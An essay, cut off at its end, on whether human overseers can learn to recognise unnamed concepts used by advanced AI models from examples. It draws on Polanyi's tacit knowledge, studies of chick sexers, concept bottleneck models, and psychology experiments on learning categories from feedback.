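# Recognising a concept without being able to name it: how far examples can support human oversight of superhuman AI

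## Recognising a concept without being able to state it

Oversight of an AI system means that the people responsible for its results check, correct or restrict what it does. Most of that work depends on explanations in words. If a loan officer asks why a model turned down an applicant and is told "short credit history", the officer can open the file and agree or object. This stops working if the model relies on a property that nobody has a word for. One proposed remedy is to use examples. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a chess model that shows a player positions containing an unfamiliar concept and creates quizzes to find the gaps in the player's understanding. The player then has to say whether a new position contains the concept. Apprentices learn many visual and manual skills in roughly this way,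 from masters who cannot explain them.

A concept is a property that a person or a model uses to group cases together and act on them. An exemplar is a case pointed to in place of a definition. Articulation means stating in words what makes something an instance, and recognition means reliably sorting new, unlabelled cases into instances and non-instances, whether or not one can say why. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that one can define "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth or by listing the properties a metro must have. A few exemplars supply only a small part of the first kind of definition. Someone who has seen the Munich and London metros can't tell from those two alone whether a tram that runs underground for half its route is also a metro.

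### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a claim he had already worked out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and may have an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. We recognise faces in the same way: any description of an acquaintance fits millions of other people, yet we could tell him apart from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but each likeness served only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only on seeing a film of him walking.

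Polanyi explains this by saying that we know things in two ways at once. We attend to a whole, such as a face, and rely on its parts, such as the set of the eyes, without attending to them. We often cannot report the parts we merely rely on. He thinks this is why universities teach students to identify diseases, rocks and plants in practical classes and not only from books. The teacher points at instances, but Polanyi says that calling this a definition "conceals a gap" which the pupil has to bridge by his own effort. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, adds that a pupil who succeeds knows the thing but, like the teacher, cannot tell it.

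Polanyi also cites experiments. Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, yet could not identify those syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years before accepting it. In a related experiment by Hefferline and his collaborators, a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight to feel. Polanyi admits that such studies cover only a narrow part of what he has in mind, and a conditioned response is very different from diagnosing a disease.

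Polanyi's claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that people can have a reliable skill before anybody has described it, which his everyday cases make hard to deny. The stronger version is that the knowledge gained in practical classes cannot be put into words. He partly qualifies this by allowing that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill after the fact, though never enough to teach the skill by description alone. Only the weaker version matters for oversight, because an overseer's ability to sort cases is useful now even if someone later finds a good description.

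### Named, recognised, or neither

People may be able to name a concept that a model uses, as birdwatchers can name a striped chest. They may be able to recognise it but not name it, as with Polanyi's example of a face in the crowd, or the skill of chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female. Or they may be able to do neither, in which case they can study a set of cases that the model treats alike for any length of time and still only guess whether the next case belongs with them.

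Naming a concept, in the sense used here, means having words that correctly pick out its cases, so a label alone is not enough. Polanyi remarks that a textbook list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, a researcher can attach a plausible word to a pattern inside a neural network without anyone having checked that the word sorts cases the way the network does.

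Training can also make a concept recognisable to people who could not see it before. Polanyi reports that medical students struggle for weeks before they can discern true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Until then, they can neither recognise the shapes nor describe them. Any claim that people cannot see a concept should therefore be qualified by which people, and after what training.

### What makes a concept superhuman

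Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what humans know, M is what a machine knows, and the overlap, M∩H, is what both know. H−M contains human concepts that the machine lacks, and M−H contains machine concepts that humans lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) illustrates M−H with the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. In a 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim says that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. In the vocabulary above, they have one exemplar of the concept but cannot recognise others.

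Kim and colleagues define a machine concept very broadly, as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine. That covers both "the machine would refuse to answer this" and "neuron 1383 fires". A concept in M−H is superhuman only if it helps the machine do some task better than people do. Superhuman performance alone does not prove that such a concept exists, since a program may win by looking further ahead without using any idea its opponent lacks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)*, the study that took chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have.

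How large M−H will become is disputed. One view is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, since their overlap has been growing for years. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this held while machines were approaching human level, and that machines that surpass it are likely to widen the gap again. Another view is that existing language is enough, because any concept can be described at sufficient length. Hewitt and colleagues partly concede this, but argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with, so people should coin new words. They add that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. An overseer could use a new word such as "concept 37" to refer to a concept, but would need exemplars to learn what it means.

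Kim cares about M−H because she thinks unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from it. The talk mostly asserts this rather than showing it, and some unpleasant surprises come from ordinary concepts. Freiesleben mentions image classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. People didn't know the model was using snow, even though everyone has the concept.

### What an overseer wants from a concept

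Take a program that tells two species of sparrow apart, partly by whether the bird has a striped chest. An overseer may want four things from that concept:

- to check whether it applies to a case (does this bird have a striped chest?);
- to correct the model when it is wrong (the program missed the stripes, so the overseer enters them and has it compute the species again);
- to predict the model's behaviour on new cases (what will it answer for a bird whose chest is half hidden by a branch?);
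- to judge whether the concept ought to count in the decision at all.

The question of whether a feature ought to count hardly arises with sparrows. With the huskies it is the whole problem, because once the overseer knows that the feature is snow, it is obvious that snow should not decide the species. Someone who had learned to sort the same photographs into the right two piles without knowing what they were sorting by could check the model's reading of a photograph and correct it, but it is hard to see on what grounds they would object to the feature. To predict what the model will do, the overseer must recognise whether the concept is present in a new case and also learn how much weight the model gives it. So recognition without words looks sufficient for checking, provides a good part of what correction and prediction need, and may help very little in judging what ought to count.

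These tasks are unusually concrete in a concept bottleneck model, a type of AI system that works in two steps. A concept encoder g turns the input x, say a photograph, into a short list of scores c = g(x) for concepts such as "white throat" or "striped chest". A simple predictor f then computes the answer y = f(c) from those scores alone, so a user can overwrite a score that looks wrong and get a new answer, f(c̃), from the altered list c̃. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built one that tells two sparrow species apart using just six concepts, and another that sorts emails into legitimate and fraudulent.

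In the email study, people working alone classified 76% of the messages correctly. Those who saw only the model's verdict reached 81%, and those who also saw its concepts reached 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. The concepts mattered more when the model was wrong. On those messages, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. Across their two studies, with 705 participants, Bogani and colleagues found that the benefits depended partly on whether users could easily identify the concepts.

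When a concept has no name, a user can still see and overwrite its score, but someone who reads "concept 212: present" cannot tell whether it is right. This is becoming a practical problem because developers no longer need to start from a list of human concepts. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) fill the bottleneck from a pool of concepts that an algorithm discovers without human annotation, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. Adding names afterwards only partly solves the problem. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) treats the name of such a feature as a hypothesis about what it does, which is often difficult to validate. Even human labels during training do not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept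 Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) point out that a score labelled "has stripes" may really follow background cues, and they address this by tying each concept to example images.

### The argument for examples

The case for overseeing unnamed concepts by example can now be stated in a form that is open to testing.

1. Examples help oversight by giving the overseer the ability to sort new cases.
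2. That ability does not need words.
3. It does need a difference between instances and non-instances that the overseer can perceive.
4. So examples carry oversight past the limits of vocabulary, and they stop where recognition stops.

Polanyi provides the main support for premise 2, but his examples are of people learning from other people about faces, rocks and diseases. Whether the same holds for a concept from a neural network is an empirical question.

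In premise 3, "perceive" has to mean that the difference reaches the senses and can come to guide the person's judgement. If it meant "consciously notice", the people in the shock experiment would be counterexamples. An overseer who says "they all look the same to me" might therefore still be able to sort the examples, so asking overseers whether they can tell them apart is not a good way to find out.

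The argument depends on Premise 1 more than it seems to. If examples also help in some way that does not require the overseer's own ability to sort, the second half of the conclusion fails, and examples would be useful even where nobody can see what they share.

### The recognition test

The way to find out is to have people sort. A recognition test takes fresh cases with known labels, which the person has not seen during learning, and asks for a judgement on each. Suppose there are 40 cases, half of them instances, in random order, and the person gets 30 right. Somebody tossing a coin could do that by luck. There are 2⁴⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers, about 1.1 trillion, all equally likely under guessing. About 1.22 billion of them contain 30 or more right answers:

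P(30 or more right) = [C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011

where C(40,k) counts the ways to choose which k answers are right. That comes to about once in 900 tries. A score of 26 is much weaker evidence, since a guesser reaches 26 or more about once in 25 tries, and in a group of thirty guessers one would expect somebody to manage it. The even split matters as well. If only 4 of the 40 cases were instances, a person who said "no" every time would score 36 and would have recognised nothing.

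A person can also beat chance without being reliable. If they get 30 of 40 cases right, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, and an overseer who is wrong on one case in four may not be fit to overrule anything. The person may also have learned the wrong concept. If one camera took all the pictures of instances, a learner can pass by recognising the camera. A careful test includes cases where such accidental links don't hold, and it measures people before they see any exemplars, to distinguish what they learned from what they could already do.

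Kim and colleagues describe a convenient case in which the labels come from the machine itself. Researchers query it for its own value of the concept on each new input and compare the person's answer with that value. A pass shows that the person sorts inputs as the machine does, but not whether the machine's grouping is sensible. Where no such query is possible, they suggest measuring whether the person gets better at the task itself, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. Kim chose chess partly because it has winners, ratings and known experts, whereas in medicine even good doctors disagree with one another.

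A fail is harder to interpret than a pass. Someone with a true accuracy of 60% has some real ability to recognise the concept, but would score at least 30 out of 40 less than 4% of the time. A whole group may also fail because the exemplars were badly chosen or too few, or because nobody told the learners when they were wrong.

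## Chick sexing, a skill taught by correction

Philosophers and psychologists often cite chick sexing as an example of a skill that people learn from cases and cannot explain. Males of the laying breeds produce no eggs and grow too slowly to sell for meat, but in most breeds they look just like females until they are five or six weeks old, and by then the farm has fed them for weeks. A trained person can tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking inside the vent, the opening under the tail. Vent sexing is still the main method in laying hatcheries in the major world markets, according to *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations* (Spasowska, Ahsan and Batkowska, 2026).

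### The work and the training

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. The chicks arrive in trays of 100, a few hours after hatching. The sexer holds one in his left hand, squeezes out its droppings, and presses with his thumbs and a forefinger until the vent turns outwards and exposes a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb, and put females on his right and males on his left. He had to be quick because opening the vent puts the chick at risk.

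Biederman and Shiffrar also interviewed five other professionals, who had worked full time for 24 years on average. The sexers estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. These figures are more believable than most self-reports, since hatcheries kept careful counts and based pay on them. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates a sexer would break even at 97.2% accuracy, or 35 right out of 36, and one with 95% accuracy would owe the hatchery $8 for every thousand chicks.

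Trainees learned by sorting live birds, which experts then checked. None of the five sexers could recall a teacher showing them a simple diagram of what to look for. They said they looked at the bead, but also that they matched birds to "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

Other accounts describe more explicit teaching. In *Chick Sexing*, Beeson (1934) told Canadian poultry farmers that nobody could learn from the textbook alone, but that trying to learn without it was equally unreasonable. Students had to compare its photographs with live chicks. Beeson reached about 80% after two weeks of occasional practice, which he thought was easy because about 80 in every 100 chicks are easy types. In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2020) draws on a history of the trade and says that sexers often learned with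 diagrams and later outgrew them. That may be why Biederman and Shiffrar's veterans remembered no diagrams. Schools may also have differed, and four of the five veterans had worked for the same company.

### Knowing without reasons

In the version philosophers tell, the chick sexer is almost always right but either has no idea how he does it or is mistaken about how, believing he relies on sight when he actually relies on smell. Star (2008), in *Moral Knowledge, Epistemic Externalism, and Intuitionism*, calls this the standard example in a dispute about what knowledge requires. Internalists hold that a person who knows something is aware of what justifies the belief, or could become aware of it just by reflecting. Externalists deny this. The example favours externalists if it seems right to say that the sexer knows a chick is male even though he could never work out by reflection how he can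 tell.

The argument does not depend on the claim about smell, and Star does not vouch for it. The claim also fits poorly with Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment, in which professionals did better than untrained people at sexing chicks from photographs, which have no smell.

Star's more serious objection to the example is that real sexers constantly hear from their employers that they are nearly always right, so on reflection they do have a reason for their judgements, namely their own record. That record is a reason to trust the sexer, but it doesn't show what it is about a particular chick that makes it recognisable as male. The philosopher Robert Brandom accepts that a reliable sexer can know without having reasons, but only as an exception within a practice where people normally ask for and give reasons. Someone else who knows the sexer's record can then treat it as a reason to believe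 him.

An overseer who had learned to recognise an unnamed concept in a model would be in the same position. They could justify overruling the model by citing a good score on a recognition test, but they could not tell the person affected by the decision what about their case mattered.

### A minute of instruction

Biederman and Shiffrar wanted to find out how much of the skill depended on one difference in shape. They gave Carlson 18 photographs of opened vents, nine male and nine female, from a 1941 article in a poultry journal, and asked him to circle the critical area in each. Inside his circles, they saw that male beads bulged outwards, while female beads were flat or hollow. Some of the sexers had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Biederman and Shiffrar sketched the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that this was the important difference.

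They then tested 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks. Each person judged the 18 photographs, knowing that half showed males, and got no feedback. Half of them then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, which told them to find the two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above. The sheet described a male bead as full and round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female bead as either pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flat. Everyone then judged the photographs again in a different order.

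The people who read the sheet improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. The comparison group, whose results cover 16 people, fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so seeing the photographs a second time does not explain the gain. The five professionals got 72% right on the same photographs.

The more telling result is that, after the instruction, the untrained people tended to misjudge the same photographs as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that judged each of the 18 photographs correctly, then correlated the groups' scores. The correlation between the untrained people and the professionals was .21 before the instruction and .82 after it, where 1 would mean that the two groups' scores rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 would mean no such relation. The novices could have improved in some way of their own while still making quite different mistakes from the professionals,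 so the shared mistakes suggest that both groups were judging by the same feature, at least in photographs.

The 1941 article was meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the results don't show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. The professionals never missed the most common types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each photograph by how often its type occurred in a sample of 10,000 chicks, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84.1%, closing about half the gap between their score and their accuracy at work. The instructed novices' expected accuracy was 89.8%.

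Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the gap comes from working with still pictures. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure of his fingers and watch the bead swell and shrink, which probably makes its shape easier to see. Some photographs were also misleading. In one, the camera angle made a hollow female bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called it male. The photographs helped the novices, however, because somebody else had already opened the vent. Biederman and Shiffrar say it is very unlikely that their trainees could have matched professionals in a hatchery.

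The paper does not discuss two weaknesses in the study. The researchers worked out the rule about shape from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it may fit those photographs better than it fits chicks in general. The rule did agree with what the sexers said, which makes a pure accident unlikely, but new photographs would have been a better test. The instruction sheet also contained two drawings for each sex, so the experiment measures the combined effect of words and labelled examples and does not show how well the words would have worked alone.

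### Labelled pictures that taught nothing

Biederman first saw these photographs in a textbook on perceptual learning, which printed the males in one column and the females in another. He studied the figure hard at first, then on and off for almost two decades, but never found what distinguished the columns. Other psychologists he asked had also tried, and all but one admitted they had failed.

These people studied perception for a living, and they were looking at correctly labelled examples of a concept that students could later learn from a few sentences and four drawings. So failing to find what a set of examples has in common is weak evidence that they have nothing simple in common. Each photograph shows a mass of folds, and somebody who does not know where to look has dozens of possible differences to consider. The most obvious guess is also partly right, which makes it harder to give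 up. Biederman and Shiffrar think untrained people took a prominent bead to mean a male, and so scored somewhat above chance but misjudged males with small beads and females with large ones. Beeson had warned in 1934 that about 40% of females still have a visible bead when they hatch.

The story is only an anecdote, and the conditions for learning were poor. Biederman had just 18 examples, most of them of unusual types, and nobody corrected his guesses. Psychologists have since directly compared correction with mere exposure, using artificial categories. Still, the story shows that correct labels are not always enough. An overseer who learns nothing from a model's page of examples may need typical cases instead of unusual ones, or just a circle around the part that matters.

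Biederman was stuck until Carlson circled the place to look. Two people trained to describe shapes could then say what was different there. The trainees in the hatcheries had similar help, because they at least knew to look at the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example, from the Cold War, in which seven drawings of tanks look too similar to tell apart until one reads that a turret with a completely curved rear belongs to a Warsaw Pact tank.

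### Whether the skill was ever tacit

In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) argues that there is nothing special about the sexer's ability. Hardly anyone can say how they recognise a chair or a tiger, so one sexer's remark, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel", is less uncanny than it sounds. Horsey thinks all these judgements rest on particular features, or cues, even when people seem to recognise the object as a whole.

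His best evidence comes from experiments on reading. In one series, psychologists asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows". People often said yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds, although most readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance.

Horsey also explains why some categories are much harder to learn than others. He suggests that people pick up cues without noticing, but only when they see many cases and attend to the relevant part of each. Their attention goes to the right place automatically with faces or animals, but with chicks somebody has to direct it. Horsey says teachers do this by explicitly pointing out the cues. The interviews with the five professionals cast some doubt on whether this describes the training in general, but the rest of the theory fits both Biederman's long failure and the quick success of an instruction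 sheet that began with where to look.

Horsey's case is weaker for rare birds. He offers no experiment on sexers, and the closest study, by Biederman and Shiffrar, supports him mainly for birds whose bead has a clear shape. For other birds, they think sexers probably do match the chick to a type they remember, perhaps using outlines peculiar to that type. Nobody in the study wrote these outlines down, but Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the critical features marked, would speed up learning. An accuracy of 89.8% is far below what a hatchery will accept. At 1960s rates, a sexer that accurate would have lost about $27 on every thousand chicks. The sheet's words and drawings cover most chicks, but most of a professional's training goes into the rest.

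Chick sexing may still be a tacit skill, meaning a reliable ability whose owner cannot fully say how it works. Nothing in Horsey's argument rules this out, and he says himself that people cannot access the process by introspection.

The history suggests that the difference could be put into words. According to Oregon State University, the Japanese researchers who discovered it in 1924, Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono, described it as a slight bump that males have and females lack. Ten years later, Beeson told readers who suspected the Japanese of having an extra sense that "there is no mystery to it". In 1985 Jerry Hokoda, a sexer with almost 40 years' experience, knew what he was looking for but struggled to describe it to a reporter for the Los Angeles Times' *It Isn't Over Easy*. He did go on to say that the male bead has a distinct form and shinier flesh.

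Whether the concept counts as tacit depends on the person and the time. A description of it was in print before Hokoda learned the trade, yet decades later Biederman could not find it in a labelled figure. People can also lose the words again, as sexers do if they stop needing their diagrams. Whether an unnamed concept in a neural network is tacit depends on the same things. Chick sexing suggests two simple steps to try before giving up on putting such a concept into words. Someone who already recognises it can mark where they look, and someone good at describing can then work from the marked cases.

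Thornton would object that this makes tacit knowledge sound like a lack of vocabulary. In his view it is practical knowledge that people can convey only by demonstrating it in context, and only to somebody with "eyes to see". The drawings on the instruction sheet partly support him, as does the hatchery, where the bead changes shape under the sexer's fingers and there is no time for a description. But his objection is about how people pass the skill on, and an overseer who can learn it only by demonstration still ends up with the skill.

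### Opening the bird

The evidence for the skill goes beyond sexers' confidence, because a chick's sex can be checked without relying on anyone's ability to spot beads. When a Japanese expert named Yogo demonstrated the method to American hatchery owners in the 1930s, he sorted 100 chicks in six and a half minutes. Sceptical poultry experts then cut the chicks open and found no mistakes, according to a newspaper report of the time headlined *Easy to Discover Baby Chicks' Sex*. Working sexers who disagreed about a bird also opened it on the spot and looked at its sex organs.

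A trainer's verdict cannot replace this check. If an expert corrects a trainee by eye, the trainee learns to agree with the expert, even when the expert is wrong, and those shared errors are marked correct. Star imagines sexers who work in a closed factory and never hear what became of their chicks. Even if they agreed about every bird, they could all be wrong.

The check also helped people acquire the skill. Thornton describes how Mr Kojima, a poultry farmer from Nagoya who had read about the theory, had to work out the practice for himself. He began with chicks 60 days old, then moved to 30 days and progressively younger ones. At 60 days a bird's sex is plain from the outside, so he could start with cases whose answer he already knew and apply what he learned to harder ones.

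Someone who learns a concept only from an AI model's labels is like a student chick sexer who has only the trainer's corrections. An independent check would need an outcome that neither the model nor the learner decides, such as a biopsy result.

Even in the hatchery, the check on sexers' judgements missed some mistakes. Customers found the males that a sexer had wrongly called female, because these grew combs and crowed, and farmers often billed him for them. But the chicks he called male were mostly dead within the day, so a female among them usually went unnoticed. Sexers knew this, and Biederman and Shiffrar report that a sexer who was unsure about a bird and did not want to cut it open could hide a possible mistake by calling it male. A study can detect this kind of error if it checks the chicks called male as well as those called female. In *A novel method for sexing day-old chicks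 using endoscope system*, Otsuka, Miyashita and colleagues (2016) confirmed their judgements by opening the birds or waiting until they were 80 days old. They were right about 95% of the males and only 86% of the females.

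## Laboratory categories that people learn but cannot describe

Chick sexing turned out to depend largely on a difference that can be described in a sentence. Psychologists can build categories that are hard to teach by description, and in the laboratory they can also choose which examples a learner sees and when to correct mistakes. Their experiments therefore bear directly on how an overseer should study examples of a concept that has no name.

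### More thick than tilted

Many of these experiments use striped discs that vary only in the width and angle of their stripes. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) gave each disc two coordinates from 0 to 100. The x coordinate rises as the stripes get finer, and the y coordinate rises as they get closer to vertical. A disc belongs to category A if y > x and otherwise to category B, so the boundary is a diagonal line.

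A disc at (50, 60) has about 1.9 stripes per degree of the viewer's visual field, at an angle of 74 degrees, and belongs to category A. A disc at (70, 60) has finer stripes at the same angle, about 2.6 per degree, and belongs to category B. No cut-off on either property alone separates the two categories. Psychologists call these information-integration categories, because the learner has to combine the two properties before deciding anything. In a rule-based category, the learner can decide about each property separately and then join the answers with a word like "and", as in "A if the stripes are thick and tilted".

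The diagonal rule can be put into English as "A if the lines are more thick than tilted". This is accurate, but most people have no idea how thick a stripe must be to count as thicker than it is tilted. Rosedahl and colleagues tested whether being told the rule helps. Their 58 students each sorted 600 discs and learned after every answer whether it was right. About half were also told the correct rule in advance and saw a reminder of it after each mistake. With the "thick and tilted" category, students who were told the rule got 82% right in the last 50 trials, against 65% for those who were not. With the diagonal category, both groups got 80%.

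The students who heard no rule did better on the diagonal category than on the one with a simple description, so a concept that is easy to state is not always easy to discover. People tend to try rules about one property first, and only 3 of the 13 uninstructed students ended up using the two-part rule.

An exact description can thus be nearly useless to somebody judging by eye. Rosedahl and colleagues point out, though, that a robot able to measure width and angle could follow the diagonal rule perfectly. An overseer with a measuring tool could do the same, but only if someone had already worked out which properties to measure.

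### Labels before or after the guess

An overseer who wants to learn such a category could study labelled examples or guess first and then see the label. Edmunds, Milton and Wills, in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, re-examined the best-known comparison of the two methods, which Ashby, Maddox and Bohil published in 2002. In the original experiment, 80 people learned to categorise single lines that varied in length and angle. They saw the category letter before the line in observational training and after it in feedback training. Unlabelled test blocks alternated with the training blocks.

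The training method made almost no difference for categories that depended on one property, such as "short lines are A", and people averaged about 95% by the last test. It made a large difference for diagonal categories. The published averages imply that people scored about 89% on these after feedback training and about 77% after observational training. The best rule on a single property would have scored about 80%, so the observers did no better than if they had used only one of the two properties, and many of them may have done so. Among the people who pressed a key on every training trial, a nameable rule best explained 70% of the observers' results in the last two tests, compared with 30% of the feedback group's. Each of these groups had only ten people.

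The two groups performed equally well at first on the diagonal categories. The feedback group then kept improving while the observers stayed at the same level, so more of the same examples would probably not have helped the observers. The order in which participants saw the line and its label made a measurable difference, but pressing a key by itself did not.

A gallery of examples under a heading is observational training. Researchers often present the features of a neural network this way, and such galleries can also misrepresent the feature, which is a separate problem. The textbook figure of chick vents that Biederman could not work out for almost two decades was a gallery too. The comparison with the laboratory is imperfect, because people can study the examples in a gallery side by side for as long as they like, whereas the lines in the laboratory appeared one at a time for half a second.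 Still, an easy remedy is to hide the labels until the overseer has made a guess.

### Correction that comes late

Ashby and his collaborators explain these results with a theory called COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". With the verbal system, a person consciously tries out rules and keeps the current one in working memory. The implicit system gradually links what the person sees to a response, without using any rule. It learns when an unexpected reward releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that were active a moment earlier. If feedback comes late, few of those connections can still be strengthened. The theory therefore predicts that delayed feedback will impair learning of diagonal categories but do little harm to learning of rules.

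Several experiments agree with the prediction. *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) compared immediate with delayed feedback on both kinds of category. Rosedahl and colleagues count this study among several in which a delay of a few seconds impaired diagonal learning but not rule learning. In *One-back reinforcement dissociates implicit-procedural and explicit-declarative category learning*, people were told the result of each judgement either immediately or after one further trial, and the one-trial delay eliminated learning of the diagonal category. In *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning* (Smith, Boomer and colleagues, 2013), people received no feedback until the end of each block of trials. This also impaired diagonal learning but not the learning of a rule about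 one property.

An overseer who reviews fifty decisions and gets a marked list at the end of the day is like the people whom Smith and colleagues made wait for feedback. If COVIS is right, the overseer may learn rules from that list but will learn almost nothing about a concept like the diagonal one.

### One way of learning or two

Other psychologists doubt that the experiments reveal two systems. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, ran four experiments on the timing and informativeness of feedback to test whether explaining the differences requires more than one system. A common objection is that most studies compared a rule about one property with a diagonal category that depends on two. Attending to two properties is harder, and poor conditions may simply do more harm when learning is harder.

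Edmunds and colleagues removed this difference. They matched the diagonal category with a two-part rule about the same lines ("short and upright lines are A") and trained 80 new people, 20 in each condition. Feedback training worked better than observational training for both categories, by a similar amount. They calculated that the data were five or six times as probable if the training method mattered equally for both categories as if the difference reported in 2002 was real. Feedback also worked better in a second experiment, in which 40 people learned an easier two-part rule. They also plotted accuracy on one category against accuracy on the other, test by test. If a single process drives both, the points for the two training methods should fall along one rising curve, and judged by eye, they did.

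Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019), in *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, raised the same kind of objection to Smith's experiment. They found that when both tasks depended on two properties, deferring the feedback no longer hurt one more than the other. However, they had changed the pictures as well as the rule. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, varied the pictures and the rule separately and reproduced both sides' results. But with the original pictures, deferral hurt diagonal learning more than learning of a two-part rule, which the objection does not predict. They conclude that neither account easily explains the whole pattern.

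A single system could still produce a skill that people cannot describe. Exemplar theory offers one possible account. As Bennett and Gobet (2025) describe it in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, people store large numbers of individual cases and compare each new case with them. Someone who sorts this way may have no rule to report. They cite a study in which five people, given enough training, learned categories with strongly curved boundaries, and an exemplar model matched their answers better than competing models did.

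If the one-system view is right, guessing before seeing the label is still good advice, and it applies more widely, because feedback also helps people learn nameable two-part concepts. Prompt correction also remains sensible, though it becomes doubtful that a delay of a few seconds is ruinous. The belief that words can't help people learn concepts they can't describe loses most of its theoretical support and has to rest on experiments like the one with "more thick than tilted". That experiment tested one rather unhelpful sentence, on discs whose two properties anyone can see at a glance. Rosedahl and colleagues themselves expect instructions to help with X-rays, where a learner has to know where to look.

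### Passing with the wrong concept

A person can do well on a diagonal category without having learned it. Rescale the two properties so that each runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the test cases are spread evenly over the resulting square. A case is an A if y > x. Now imagine a learner who looks only at the stripes' width and says "A" whenever x is below some cut-off t. This learner makes two kinds of mistake. Cases with x < t that lie below the diagonal are really Bs, and they fill a triangle of area t²/2. Cases with x > t that lie above it are really As, and they fill a triangle of area (1 − t)²/2. So

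share of errors = t²/2 + (1 − t)²/2

The error rate is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the best rule that uses only one property is right 75% of the time. On a recognition test of 40 cases, a learner using that rule would average 30 correct answers, too many to put down to luck. The learner would pass despite having learned the wrong concept, "coarse stripes", which is easy to name.

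A two-part rule of the form "A if x is below one cut-off and y is above another" does better still. With the best cut-offs, 2/3 for x and 1/3 for y, it is right five times in six, or about 33 times out of 40.

A tester can expose these learners with pairs of cases that mirror each other across the diagonal, such as (0.2, 0.3) with (0.3, 0.2), and (0.8, 0.9) with (0.9, 0.8). The first case in each pair is an A and the second a B. The width rule and the two-part rule each give both members of a pair the same answer, so they get one right and one wrong. A rule's answers can differ only where one of its cut-offs falls between the two cases, so the test should spread its pairs along the whole diagonal. Somebody using a simple rule will then score not much above half, while somebody who has learned the diagonal can get both members of every pair right. But close pairs are also hard to tell apart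 by eye, and a person may fail them for that reason alone. The tester can check for this by asking which of the two discs has the finer stripes.

Edmunds and colleagues asked their participants to describe how they had sorted the lines. Of those who reported a strategy, 45% in the two-part condition described the correct rule, and nobody in the diagonal condition did. Yet everybody whose answers seemed to follow a diagonal boundary reported using some explicit rule. They may have misdescribed what they were doing, or the statistical method may have wrongly credited them with the diagonal. Edmunds and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because people in related studies were able to say that they had judged by overall similarity. In the diagonal condition, the method also gave the diagonal boundary only a 30% to 38% chance of being a better account than a two-part rule. So some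 of the people who appear to have learned an indescribable category may have learned a describable approximation to it.

### A mammogram in half a second

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram is abnormal before they have found anything wrong with it. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, review the experiments on these first impressions. Researchers usually report the results as d′, which compares how often people call abnormal images abnormal with how often they say the same of normal ones:

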